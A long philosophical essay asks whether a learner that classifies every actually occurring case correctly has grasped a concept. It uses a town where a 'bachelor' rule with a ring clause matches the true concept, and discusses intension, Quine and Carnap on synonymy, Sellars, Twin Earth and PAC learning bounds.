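# Whether a learner that classifies natural examples correctly has learned the concept when it fails on hypothetical cases

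## The question and the terms in which it is stated

The usual test of whether someone has learned a concept is classification. A child who applies "dog" to dogs and not to cats gets credit for knowing what a dog is, and psychologists often judge animals and adult volunteers similarly. These tests normally use cases that actually occur. A learner could classify all of these correctly by following a rule that would misclassify some case that has never occurred. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether that learner has the concept, has a different concept, or has only an ability to recognize instances.

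In an invented town, no unmarried man ever wears a wedding ring, while some married men do and some do not. A newcomer learns the word "bachelor" from a teacher who points out people who are bachelors and people who are not. The teacher means "unmarried man", but the newcomer settles on the rule "unmarried man who does not wear a wedding ring". She still classifies everyone in town correctly, because every man her rule picks out is unmarried and, since no unmarried man there wears a ring, the rule leaves none of them out.

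Now suppose that Tom, an unmarried man, puts on his late grandfather's wedding ring. The teacher still counts him as a bachelor, but under the newcomer's rule he is not one until he takes the ring off.

The perfect match between the two descriptions is stipulated for the town and does not hold elsewhere. Some unmarried men wear rings that they inherited, or wear them for a part in a play or to discourage strangers in bars. A newcomer to an ordinary city would sooner or later meet such a man, misclassify him and perhaps be corrected. Because of the stipulation, a newcomer to the town will never see evidence against the ring clause, however long she watches the people there.

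A rule based on a merely fallible sign is different because more observation would expose its failures. If she had settled on "man without a ring", her rule would already fail in the town, where some married men leave their rings at home.

| Person | "Bachelor" | "Unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" | "Man without a ring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married man with a ring (occurs in the town) | no | no | no |
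| Married man without a ring (occurs) | no | no | yes |
| Unmarried man without a ring (occurs) | yes | yes | yes |
| Unmarried man with a ring (does not occur) | yes | no | no |

"Unmarried man" is the standard definition of "bachelor", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) uses it to illustrate the classical theory, on which concepts are built out of simpler ones that give necessary and sufficient conditions. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) raises the case of the Pope, an unmarried man whom many people would hesitate to call a bachelor. This case doesn't affect the example here, because anyone who wants to add "eligible" to the definition can add it to both descriptions, and Tom will still fit only one of them. The example relies only on verdicts about who is a bachelor, so it doesn't depend on the classical theory either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor sees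 no reason to think that the concept "unmarried" is part of the concept "bachelor", and in *Having Concepts* (2004) he allows that "bachelor" may have no parts, yet he could agree that Tom remains a bachelor with the ring on.

### Terms

A concept is an element of thought that recombines with others. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) gives the example of the thought that birds fly, which uses the thinker's concept of birds and her concept of flying. She can use either concept again in other thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main views: that concepts are mental representations, that they are abilities, and that they are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words.

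To possess a concept is to be able to think of things as falling under it. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, separates the question of what concepts are from the question of what it is to possess one. The newcomer's case concerns the second question, but the answer to the first affects it. If the concept "cat" is simply an ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them, then sorting well is a large part of having the concept, and the dispute will be over which cats, real or imagined, the ability has to cover. If the concept is a representation, sorting well is at best evidence that the thinker has it.

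Fodor takes the second side. He claims that practically all English-speaking philosophy of the last century treated having a concept as knowing how to sort or infer, and that cognitive psychologists assume the same. His alternative is that having the concept "dog" is being able to think about dogs "as such", and nothing more. Some philosophers who reject the sorting test also disagree with Fodor. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that God might keep giving someone the ability to think about a thing without giving him the concept. McGinn also points out that an animal may have a thing in mind without conceptualising it, and that defining the relevant thinking as thinking by means of the concept would be circular. The definition of possession given above has the same limitation, because it describes what having a concept enables a thinker to do and leaves open what having it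 consists in.

The extension of a concept is the set of actual things it applies to. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of explaining "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth. Two concepts are coextensive when they have the same extension in the actual world. In the story, the town is the actual world, and "bachelor" and "unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" are coextensive there. The intension of a concept is the rule that determines, for every possible case, whether the concept applies. *A Critique of David Chalmers' and Frank Jackson's Account of Concepts* (2013) presents it formally as a function from possible worlds to extensions.

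A natural case is an instance or non-instance of the concept that occurs in the learner's ordinary environment. The definition includes non-instances because a learner who called everyone a bachelor would classify every bachelor correctly. A hypothetical case is one that could occur but does not in that environment. Whether a case is natural or hypothetical therefore depends on the environment. For example, an unmarried man with a ring is a natural case in London but a hypothetical case in the town.

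People can describe hypothetical cases and sometimes build them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* repeats an old story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. The definition may have worked well enough for the creatures Athenians ordinarily met, but it got the plucked chicken wrong. Nobody thinks Plato could have saved it by objecting that chickens normally have feathers.

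"Bachelor" is the target concept, the one the teacher meant the newcomer to acquire. "Unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" is a rival concept, meaning one that agrees with the target on every natural case but disagrees with it on at least one hypothetical case.

### The argument

The example supports a short argument.

1. Concepts that differ on some possible case are different concepts.
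2. A learner can match the target on all natural cases and miss it on a hypothetical one.
3. To have the target concept, a learner's use must follow the target, and not a rival that agrees with it on the natural cases.

Therefore, accuracy on natural cases is not sufficient for having the concept.

Anyone who thinks a concept is just its extension will reject premise 1. The two descriptions cover exactly the same men in the town, so on that view there is only one concept. An example of Fodor's makes this hard to accept. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can still think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs. And if Granny came to prefer cats, dogs would no longer be her favourites but would still be dogs. Premise 1 fits better with the view that concepts divide up possible individuals as well as actual ones, which Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change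 the Subject*, finds intuitive.

Premise 1 does not imply that concepts which agree on every possible case are the same. Fodor mentions "triangle" and "closed trilateral", and "two" and "the only even prime". The concepts in each pair agree on every possible case, but he thinks a person could have the first without the second. If he is right, even a perfect score on hypothetical cases would not show which concept in such a pair a learner had. This does not affect the argument about the newcomer, because her rule and the teacher's give different answers about Tom.

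Premise 2 requires only one possible learner. It does not imply that people often learn words in this way, or that a person with ordinary interests would ever care about rings. It also assumes, in the learner's favor, success on all the natural cases, whereas real training supplies only a sample of them. There are theorems about how far success on a sample carries over to new cases drawn in the same way, but even a learner who had met everyone in town would have met no one like Tom with his ring on.

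Freiesleben describes the same problem in image classifiers. Researchers sometimes look for a concept inside a classifier by collecting pictures with and without, say, a basketball, and then finding a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures, the direction may correspond to "orange" rather than "basketball". The researchers created this ambiguity by defining the concept through a set of examples that fits both.

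The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and on the word "follow". Fodor gives a case with the same structure as the ring. Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept "barker" but lacks the concept "dog" could sort dogs from everything else without error. Fodor writes that the concept the sorting manifests depends on the person's criterion, and so in part on what the person would do with a dog that did not bark or a barking thing that was not a dog. He thinks this much ought to be uncontroversial, but admits that it is hard to explain what it is to have a criterion "in mind".

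He then uses this point to object that a theory explaining possession by sorting would be circular. The only sorting that guarantees possession of "dog" is sorting according to the concept "dog", and nobody can do that without already having the concept. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to analyse possession as an ability to sort. It does not damage premise 3, which is only a condition that a possessor has to meet, not an explanation of possession in other terms. Such a condition can be true even if it is circular, but the circularity means that premise 3 gives little help in deciding whether a particular learner meets it.

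The argument also has a gap. Premise 2 gives us a learner who misses a hypothetical case, while premise 3 rules out a learner who follows a rival. These need not be the same learner, since someone might follow the target and still make a mistake. The conclusion requires a further premise, that at least one learner who is right about all the natural cases is right because she follows a rival. The newcomer seems to be such a learner, but only because the story describes her that way. An observer in the town who heard her say "Tom is not a bachelor" would have to consider other explanations.

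### Three diagnoses of the failing learner

The newcomer may have the rival concept, using "bachelor" to mean an unmarried male without a ring. Since Tom wears a ring, what she thinks about him is then true, and her only error is about what other people in the town mean by the word. On the classical theory, people acquire a complex concept by assembling its parts, so she could have acquired this one by including a part too many.

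Or she may have the target concept and make a mistake. She and her teacher are both thinking about bachelors, but she believes that a bachelor cannot wear a wedding ring, so what she thinks about Tom is false. Shea separates a concept from the thinker's "conceptions", the information she uses to classify things and reason about them. He also distinguishes two senses in which a thinker uses a concept to "pick out" things. She can refer to them with it, or she can sort them with it, and she can sort them wrongly. Shea's example is a patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. The patient's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, which is why a doctor can correct him instead of just noting that he speaks another language. Perhaps the ring clause is likewise a false belief that the newcomer has stored under the correct concept of bachelors.

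The last possibility is that the learner has a recognition method and no concept. A recognition method picks out instances by signs that accompany the concept, whether or not those signs are what makes them instances. For example, an automatic gate at a men's club might open when the marriage register has no entry for the visitor and a camera detects no ring on his hand. In the town, the gate admits all and only the bachelors. It would turn Tom away, but it has no thought about him that could be true or false.

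Whether a method counts as a concept depends on how demanding the definition of a concept is. Shea notes that animal researchers often require only that responses generalise at the level of a category. By that standard, a good enough method might count as a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, sets criteria that are stricter, though still meant to be modest. The thinker must be able to recombine its representations systematically and to use them when the thing represented is absent. Boge also draws on a proposal that a creature cannot have only one concept. To have a concept of one colour, for example, it needs a concept of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. The gate has none of these abilities, so it cannot consider, for instance,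 whether Tom's brother is also a bachelor.

Boge proposes an intermediate category for deep neural networks, the "functional concept proxy". This is a structure inside a network that gives it abilities like those human reasoners get from concepts, but that fails in certain circumstances, in ways that reveal it as a stand-in. On this proposal, failure on unusual cases is some evidence for the recognition-method diagnosis. The evidence cannot be conclusive, because a person with the rival concept and a person with a false belief about bachelors would both turn Tom away, as the gate does.

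If one possible learner gets every natural case right by using a rival concept, or a method that involves no concept, then accuracy on natural cases is not sufficient for having the concept. A defender of sufficiency therefore has to hold that every learner that gets the natural cases right and Tom wrong has the concept "bachelor" and is only mistaken about Tom. That is quite plausible for a newcomer who would say "oh, I was wrong" as soon as her teacher explained that rings have nothing to do with being a bachelor. It is much less plausible for one who would say that the teacher must be talking about something else, and not plausible at all for the gate.

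## What a concept says about cases that do not occur

Premise 1 of the argument was that two concepts are different if they differ on some possible case. If every concept either applies or does not apply to each possible case, the premise is close to trivial, because one concept cannot both apply and fail to apply to the same man in the same circumstances. The dispute is over whether concepts have a definite answer for every possible case. Nobody in the town has ever seen an unmarried man wearing a wedding ring, and it is fair to ask what could make it true that the concept "bachelor" applies to one.

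### Intension as a function

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is the way they are. A concept's intension assigns to each world the set of things in it that fall under the concept. Equivalently, it is a function that takes an individual in a world and returns "yes" or "no". Coextensive concepts apply to the same things in the actual world, but their intensions differ if they apply to different things in any other world.

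Suppose the town has just three men. Tom is unmarried and wears no ring, Sam is married and wears one, and Will is married but doesn't wear one. The table lists which men fall under each concept in each of four worlds.

| World | "Bachelor" | "Unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" |
|---|---|---|
| The town as it is | Tom | Tom |
| Will never married | Tom, Will | Tom, Will |
| Tom puts on a wedding ring | Tom | nobody |
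| Sam never married but wears a ring anyway | Tom, Sam | Tom |

Watching the town gives evidence about the first row only. Some hypothetical cases would not help distinguish the two concepts either, since the concepts also match in the world where Will stayed single.

Rudolf Carnap worked out a formal version of this idea in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* describes its large influence on later work in logic and linguistics. Carnap represented each world by a "state-description", a set that contains, for every atomic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation. Two sentences have the same intension if and only if they agree in truth value in every state-description. The language's semantic rules alone determine a sentence's intension, but finding its extension usually also requires investigating the facts.

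Three atomic sentences about Tom, that he is a bachelor, that he is married and that he wears a ring, produce eight state-descriptions. Some are absurd, such as those in which he is a married bachelor. Carnap later suggested excluding these with "meaning postulates". The teacher's postulate would be that a man is a bachelor if and only if he is not married. The newcomer's would be that a man is a bachelor if and only if he is not married and wears no ring. Each postulate leaves four state-descriptions. Three are the same on both lists, and they match the three kinds of men in the town. In the fourth on each list, Tom is unmarried and wears a ring, but he is a bachelor only on the teacher's list.

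Choosing between the postulates means choosing between the concepts. The formal system works equally well with either postulate, so which one is right for a particular speaker must depend on something outside the system.

### Quine's objection

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, doubts that anyone has explained what meaning involves beyond extension. He begins with the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may be true of exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. He doesn't deny this difference, but he argues that philosophers who want a kind of sameness stricter than sameness of extension can't say what it is without assuming it.

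Quine considers the proposal that two expressions have the same meaning if either can replace the other in any sentence without changing its truth value, leaving aside phrases like "bachelor of arts" and words in quotation marks. How strict this test is depends on the language. A language with predicates, variables, and logical words like "not", "and" and "all", but nothing like "necessarily" or "would have", is extensional, meaning that any two predicates true of the same things can replace each other everywhere. In such a language, if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are interchangeable, that shows only that all and only bachelors are in fact unmarried men. It doesn't show that this is due to the meanings of the words, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are also interchangeable but differ in meaning.

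In the town, the ring rival also passes the substitution test. Replacing "bachelor" with the rival changes "Tom would still be a bachelor if he put on a ring" from true to false, but that sentence is a contrary-to-fact conditional, and the extensional language has none. Quine thinks this language is adequate for classical mathematics and for scientific discourse generally, except where science uses "debatable devices" such as these conditionals and modal adverbs.

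Adding "necessarily" makes the test strict enough. Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors. If "unmarried man" can replace "bachelor" in that sentence, then it is also true that necessarily all and only bachelors are unmarried men. On the intended reading of "necessarily", this means that the equivalence is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning. The rival involving rings now fails, because bachelors do not necessarily go without rings. But Quine objects that we understand this "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic", and the test was supposed to help explain analyticity. He concedes that the argument is not flatly circular, but compares it to "a closed curve in space".

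Appealing to possible worlds does not avoid the difficulty. Robert Brandom points out in *Modality and Normativity* that possible-worlds semantics uses modal vocabulary of the kind Quine distrusted. The formal apparatus also does not explain how we could know anything about merely possible worlds, or even talk about them. The table of worlds above records verdicts but gives no independent reason to accept them.

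Still, Quine's argument does only limited damage to premise 1, because he attacks claims of sameness, such as the claim that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" have the same meaning, whereas premise 1 claims a difference. To show that two concepts differ in intension, it's enough to find a possible case to which only one of them applies, and nobody needs a theory of analyticity to know that Tom could put on a ring. Someone who rejected even this everyday use of "could" would have trouble saying that a glass would have broken if someone had dropped it.

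Another question is whether there is any fact about how a particular speaker's concept applies to Tom with the ring on. In a later essay, Quine argued that a lexicographer without a definition of synonymy has nothing to be right or wrong about.

### Carnap's test

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, replied by describing what the lexicographer could be wrong about. He imagines a linguist who knows no German studying how one man, Karl, uses it. By pointing at things and noting what Karl says, the linguist can find out which animals Karl calls "Hund", which he refuses to call "Hund", and which he won't classify either way. The result is a hypothesis about the word's extension, which may be wrong because Karl may misunderstand or get his facts wrong, and because the linguist has to generalise to animals Karl has not seen. Quine accepted inquiries of this kind.

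Carnap supposes that two linguists agree about every actual thing to which Karl applies a word, even if they survey the whole world. They can still disagree about the word's intension, because many properties, possibly infinitely many, have the same extension. One linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, nothing Karl says about actual animals will be evidence for one translation over the other.

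Carnap's linguist therefore asks about possible animals. He can describe an animal like a horse but with one horn in the middle of its forehead, point to a horse and ask Karl to imagine it with a horn, or show him a picture. If Karl would call it a "Pferd", that confirms "horse or unicorn", and if he refuses, that confirms "horse". The linguist does not need to use the word "possible" or say whether such animals exist. Karl is used to answering questions about things that may not exist, because people often discuss plans, dreams and fairy tales.

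The same technique would distinguish the newcomer's rule from her teacher's. The linguist would describe an unmarried man wearing his grandfather's wedding ring and ask both the newcomer and her teacher whether the man is a bachelor.

Carnap adds an example about words that apply to nothing. Ordinary dictionaries translate "Einhorn" as "unicorn" and "Kobold" as "goblin". Because there are no unicorns or goblins, a dictionary with the two translations switched would still get every extension right. Anyone who thinks a translation only has to get extensions right must say that tradition among lexicographers is the only reason to prefer the usual dictionary. Carnap asks whether a person who had learned both languages from everyday use, without lessons or dictionaries, would accept the switched one, and it's hard to believe that they would.

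The procedure also reveals questions that speakers have never settled. Karl can tell human beings from other living animals almost without hesitation. But if the linguist describes a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, Karl may not know whether to call it a "Mensch". Carnap calls this intensional vagueness, and concludes that Karl doesn't completely understand his own word. This hardly bothers Karl, since he is unlikely to meet such a creature. Carnap therefore describes a speaker's use of a word by two conditions, one under which the speaker applies it and another under which he denies it, with a gap between them for unsettled cases. Real newcomers to the town might have such a gap about rings. A person who had never considered whether a bachelor could wear one would match neither the teacher nor the newcomer in the story.

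### Carnap's robot

According to Carnap, a word's intension for a speaker is roughly the general condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Intension is therefore a matter of dispositions, which can be investigated in two ways. For example, one can find out how fast a car can accelerate at ten miles per hour by driving it or by studying its engine and calculating. In 1955 nobody knew enough about the brain to calculate a human speaker's dispositions, so Carnap considers a robot whose blueprint the investigator has.

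The robot has three inputs. The investigator either shows it an object through the first or gives it a description of a kind of object, perhaps on a punched card, through the second. He enters a predicate through the third, and the robot answers yes or no, or abstains. He could try many combinations, but he may be able to work out the answers in advance from the robot's blueprint and the laws of physics. He begins with simple predicates and objects he shows the robot. Once he has interpreted some of the robot's words, he uses them to write descriptions that leave out the predicate he is testing.

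With this method, the investigator can calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn even though nobody can show it one. He runs into trouble only when the hypothetical object would break a law that he needs for the calculation. Carnap's example is a piece of liquid iron at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. To assume that the robot's iron cogwheels hold their shape, the investigator needs the law that iron is solid at that temperature. If he also assumes that the robot is looking at the liquid iron, he contradicts himself and can derive any answer. He can avoid this by using the second input, since a card that describes the liquid iron breaks no law.

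If the newcomer were such a robot, an engineer could find the ring clause in her design without showing her an unmarried man who wears a ring. But the engineer could do the same with the automatic gate at the men's club, which has no thoughts about bachelors. Carnap avoids crediting gates with concepts by assuming from the start that his robot can use a language. His test can therefore identify which condition a language user follows in using a word, but not what it takes to be a language user.

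### How far the reply succeeds

Carnap answers the claim that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. The two translations of "Pferd" lead to different predictions about what Karl will say, so Karl can prove one of the linguists wrong. Karl can answer only finitely many questions, and other translations will fit all the answers he has given so far. Carnap regards this as the ordinary uncertainty of induction, which affects extensions as well.

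Carnap's appeal to possible cases is more open to attack. He counts as possible any kind of object that someone can describe without self-contradiction, and Quine had already argued that self-contradiction, in the broad sense this requires, needs explaining as much as analyticity does. One has to know what "bachelor" means to know whether "married bachelor" is self-contradictory. This seems to me a sound criticism of any attempt to define analyticity by the test. But the test still works for the newcomer, because the linguist can describe Tom without using the word "bachelor", and "unmarried man with a wedding ring" is not self-contradictory.

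A more serious problem is that people's answers depend on their beliefs as well as their concepts. If Karl won't call the horned animal a "Pferd", his concept may exclude horned animals, or he may believe that a horn is a sure sign of another species. The linguist could ask Karl what he would call the animal if both its parents were ordinary horses, but his answer would depend on his beliefs about breeding. Quine thought it a mistake to assume that a statement's truth can in general be divided into a part due to language and a part due to fact. Carnap has shown that there is a fact about what Karl would say, but not how much of it is due to the concept.

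If Karl would call the man-hawk a "Mensch" and his neighbour would not, their words differ in intension by Carnap's definition, and by premise 1 the two men have different concepts of a human being. Few people would share any concept if disagreement about such remote cases were enough to make their concepts differ. It seems better to keep premise 1 and deny that a concept's intension is just whatever a speaker is disposed to say. Some of Karl's answers would then be mistakes about his own concept.

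### Sellars on concepts and laws

Carnap locates the modal content of a word in a speaker's dispositions, while Sellars (1948), in *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them*, locates it in laws. Sellars starts from the philosopher C. I. Lewis's distinction between claiming that everything that exists and has a certain property also has a second property, and claiming that any thinkable thing with the first property must have the second. In the town, every unmarried man goes without a ring, so the first kind of claim is true of them, but the second is false because an unmarried man with a ring is thinkable.

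Sellars considers generalisations that hold in every world of a family, not only in the actual world. They are not true by definition in Kant's sense, because their subjects do not contain their predicates. The basic descriptive words of a language get their meanings from these generalisations, each by playing a different part in them. Sellars admits that it sounds surprising for meaning to depend on what is the case, but explains that it depends on what is the case throughout the family.

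A person might apply the word "copper" to the right samples but have no expectations about how copper would behave if someone heated it, hammered it or passed a current through it. Roughly, Sellars's view is that she would be attaching a label to things without having the concept of copper. The laws that give the concept its content also determine much of what would happen to copper in circumstances that never arise.

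Carnap and Sellars therefore disagree about which hypothetical cases matter. Carnap includes all logically possible ones, and says the linguist should ask Karl to consider exceptions even to what Karl believes is a law of nature. For Carnap, then, liquid iron at 60 degrees can help to fix the intension of a word. For Sellars, if the law that iron is solid at that temperature helps to give "iron" its meaning, then no world in the family contains liquid iron at 60 degrees, and a speaker's reaction to the description is not evidence about that concept. His view would rule out some of the stranger examples in philosophy, and with them some possible rivals. It would still allow the example of Tom, because putting on a ring breaks no law of nature.

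Brandom developed Sellars's idea into what he calls the modal Kant-Sellars thesis. A review of his *From Empiricism to Expressivism* states it as the principle that every empirical descriptive concept has modal consequences. In Brandom's version, anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything needed, in principle, to use words like "would" and "must".

Ordinary learning gives some support to the view that using a descriptive word requires accepting conditionals about what would be true in other circumstances. On Monday a teacher tells a newcomer that Tom is a bachelor. By Tuesday Tom has had a haircut, changed his coat and crossed the street. If the newcomer had no idea which of these changes could matter, she would have to ask the teacher again, and again on Wednesday. To use the word, she has to assume that Tom would still be a bachelor if he changed his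 coat. If this is right, Quine cannot easily keep the descriptive words of science while treating such conditionals as optional.

However, men in the town change their coats every day, so the newcomer can learn from natural cases that coats don't matter. To use the word, she needs a view about ordinary changes, which she could have without any view about rings. The argument therefore shows that a concept must have some modal content, but not that this content reaches every possible case. Karl's hesitation over the man-hawk suggests that it often doesn't.

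### Water on Twin Earth

The table of worlds was based on the assumption that each world has one correct answer to the question of who in it is a bachelor. For some words, a world can have two correct answers, depending on how one asks the question.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water", but instead of H2O it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. He sets the story in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who shares all his thoughts and feelings. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ, because each man used it for whatever is the same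 liquid as the stuff around him.

We can consider a possible world whose lakes contain XYZ as actual or as counterfactual, and whether those lakes contain water may depend on which we do. If we consider it as actual, we suppose that chemists have been mistaken and the lakes around us have always contained XYZ. We would then conclude that water is XYZ and that the lakes do contain water. If we consider it as counterfactual, we suppose that the chemists are right about our lakes and ask whether the lakes would have contained water if they had contained XYZ. On Putnam's view, they would have contained something that merely resembled water.

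The philosopher David Chalmers uses two functions to separate these questions. The primary intension gives a concept's extension in each world considered as actual. The secondary intension gives its extension in each world considered as counterfactual, with the facts about our world held fixed. The table shows whether the liquid in the lakes is water.

| | Lakes of H2O | Lakes of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
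| If our own lakes contain H2O | yes | no |
| If our own lakes contain XYZ | no | yes |

The primary intension corresponds to the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where both answers are "yes". The secondary intension corresponds to the top row, because our lakes contain H2O. A similar table for "bachelor" would have identical rows, because who counts as a bachelor in a world doesn't depend on which world is actual, so the verdict on Tom is the same under both intensions.

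For words like "water", premise 1 needs to specify which function it is about. "Water" and "H2O" have the same secondary intension but different primary ones, because we can make sense of discovering that water is not H2O. "Water" and "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes" have roughly the same primary intension but different secondary ones, because they disagree about the counterfactual world with lakes of XYZ. If a difference in either function makes two concepts distinct, then all three concepts are distinct, which is surely the intuitive result.

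Oscar and his double are harder to classify because their words have the same primary intension but different secondary intensions. If a difference in secondary intension is enough to make two concepts different, they had different concepts of water in 1750, even though they would have given the same answers to any question a linguist asked. Carnap's test could not have revealed this difference, because he defines intension by a speaker's willingness to apply a word and restricts the test to observable properties, which in 1750 did not include being H2O. His test is better suited to finding primary intensions. The distinction between the two intensions also means that someone who hears a description of lakes full of XYZ and says "that's water" is not necessarily mistaken. She may have taken the question to be about what our own lakes could turn out to contain.

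### Concepts that agree in every case

Even if a learner answered correctly about every possible case, under both readings of the question, its answers would not show whether it had the concept "triangle" or "closed trilateral", a pair Fodor uses. By Carnap's formal criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the sentences "this is a triangle" and "this is a closed trilateral" have the same intension if the rules of the language guarantee that they are equivalent. Yet one learner may count corners and another count edges, and either might not know that the two counts always agree. Fodor's view that such pairs are different concepts is hard to reject here.

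Questions other than whether a figure is a triangle can sometimes separate the two learners. The letter Z is not closed, so neither learner will classify it as a triangle. But it has three strokes and two angles, so the learner who counts edges will get three and the learner who counts corners will get two. They agree about which figures are triangles but disagree when they use parts of their concepts to answer other questions.

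Quine mentions in a footnote that Carnap and C. I. Lewis had both suggested ways to derive a narrower kind of synonymy from the broad kind he was discussing. Carnap requires two expressions to have matching structures, with each part of one having the same intension as the corresponding part of the other. "Having three angles" and "having three sides" fail this requirement because "angle" and "side" differ in intension. This works well for concepts that have parts. If two concepts without parts agreed in every possible case, one would have to look instead at how the learner arrives at her answers, or at what else she infers from them.

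## What success on a sample of natural cases guarantees

Premise 2 is that the newcomer classifies every natural case correctly. In practice she would meet only part of the town, find a rule that fits the people she has met, and hope that it fits the rest. Computer scientists have proved strong theorems about when this hope is reasonable, but none gives her a reason to drop the ring clause.

### Valiant's model

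In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps without being explicitly programmed. He defined a concept as a function that takes a list of yes-or-no features, such as "is a man" and "is married", and returns yes or no. The learner has two sources of information. One supplies positive examples at random, with probabilities that are set by nature and need not be known to the learner. The other, the "oracle", indicates whether a case the learner chooses is an instance of the concept.

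A class of concepts is learnable if a single feasible procedure works for every concept in the class, whatever the probabilities of the examples. With high probability, the procedure must produce a rule that never accepts a non-instance and rejects only a small fraction of instances, weighted by how common they are. Later versions of the definition usually allow both kinds of error. Computer scientists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, because the sample may be unlucky and the rule may be slightly wrong.

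The newcomer's rule meets even Valiant's stricter definition. It accepts only bachelors, and it accepts every bachelor who lives in the town. Plato's definition of a human as a "featherless biped" would fail, because Valiant rules out false positives in all possible cases, including plucked chickens.

One of Valiant's procedures would lead the newcomer to the ring clause. In the procedure's simplest form, the learner starts by requiring every feature on a list and drops a requirement whenever a positive example fails to meet it. When the newcomer meets her first bachelor with a beard, she drops the requirement that bachelors be clean-shaven. But no bachelor in the town wears a ring, so she never drops the requirement that bachelors wear no ring.

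Valiant also allows examples with some features left blank, which count as positive only if every way of filling in the blanks would give an instance of the concept. She would drop the clause about rings if she saw a card that read "unmarried man" with the space for rings left blank. But whoever wrote the card would already have decided that Tom is still a bachelor with a ring on.

### How many examples are enough

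Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, states the central theorem for a learner who considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is the target. The sample distribution D gives the probabilities with which cases turn up, both in training and in testing. A hypothesis is "good" if it agrees with the target on at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases drawn from D. Suppose the learner sees

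m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

independent examples, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all the examples is good.

The result holds because a bad hypothesis agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and therefore agrees on all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is less than |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this bound is at most |H|e^(−εm), which equals δ when m has the value above.

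Suppose the newcomer considers twenty features, and each of her possible rules requires some of them and ignores the others, which gives her 2^20, or 1,048,576, rules. The teacher's rule requires two features, being a man and being unmarried, and the ring rule adds a third, not wearing a wedding ring. If ε and δ are both 0.01, m is about 1,847. With a sample of that size, there is at least a 99% chance that every rule that fits everyone in the sample is right about at least 99% of the town. Forty features would give her about a trillion rules, but m would rise only to about 3,230, because it depends on the logarithm of |H|.

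If the probability of sampling an unmarried man with a ring is zero, the ring rule fits every sample, however large. Requiring higher accuracy doesn't rule it out, because its error rate is already zero. Premise 2 therefore does not depend on the sample being too small.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is an unmarried man with a ring. A sample of 1,847 people will include no such man about 83% of the time, since 0.9999^1847 is about 0.83. The ring rule then fits the whole sample, and it also counts as good, because it's right about 99.99% of people. The newcomer would need to meet about 46,000 people to have a 99% chance of finding one of these men. To rule out the ring rule by the theorem, she would have to set ε just below 1 in 10,000, which requires about 185,000 examples, because the theorem covers a million rules at once.

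This standard for a good rule can be easy to meet. If fewer than one person in a hundred were a bachelor, the rule "nobody is a bachelor" would meet it. Valiant's original definition excludes that rule because he measures missed bachelors as a fraction of all bachelors, but it still allows the ring rule.

For infinite sets of hypotheses, VC-dimension replaces |H|. It is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "aged between a and b" have VC-dimension 2. They can label two ages in all four ways, but no such rule includes the youngest and oldest of three people and leaves out the middle one. A learner can therefore learn an age range from a modest sample. But if nobody in town is between 60 and 70, the learner can't tell from any sample whether the range ends at 61 or 69.

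### The art gallery

Aaronson thinks the theorem's most serious drawback is its assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The theorem describes a student preparing for an exam with last year's problems, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena different in kind from anything yet observed. Aaronson follows the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that science aims at explanations with "reach". We can use such explanations to work out what would happen in situations that have never occurred, such as the Sun suddenly disappearing. Aaronson regards finding a good mathematical model of this kind of learning as an open problem.

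The newcomer's teacher could explain in one sentence that a bachelor is a man who hasn't married, and that people in the town wear rings only to show that they have married. A newcomer who understood this would know how to classify Tom without having seen anyone like him, and would also know why the ring rule had worked so well.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Aaronson reports a defence of the model by the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani. A baby learning the word "chair" sees some chairs and some other things, and forms rules such as "a chair has four legs" and "you can sit on one". These rules may fail in a modern art gallery, but someone who never goes to one has no reason to worry about the chair-like objects there.

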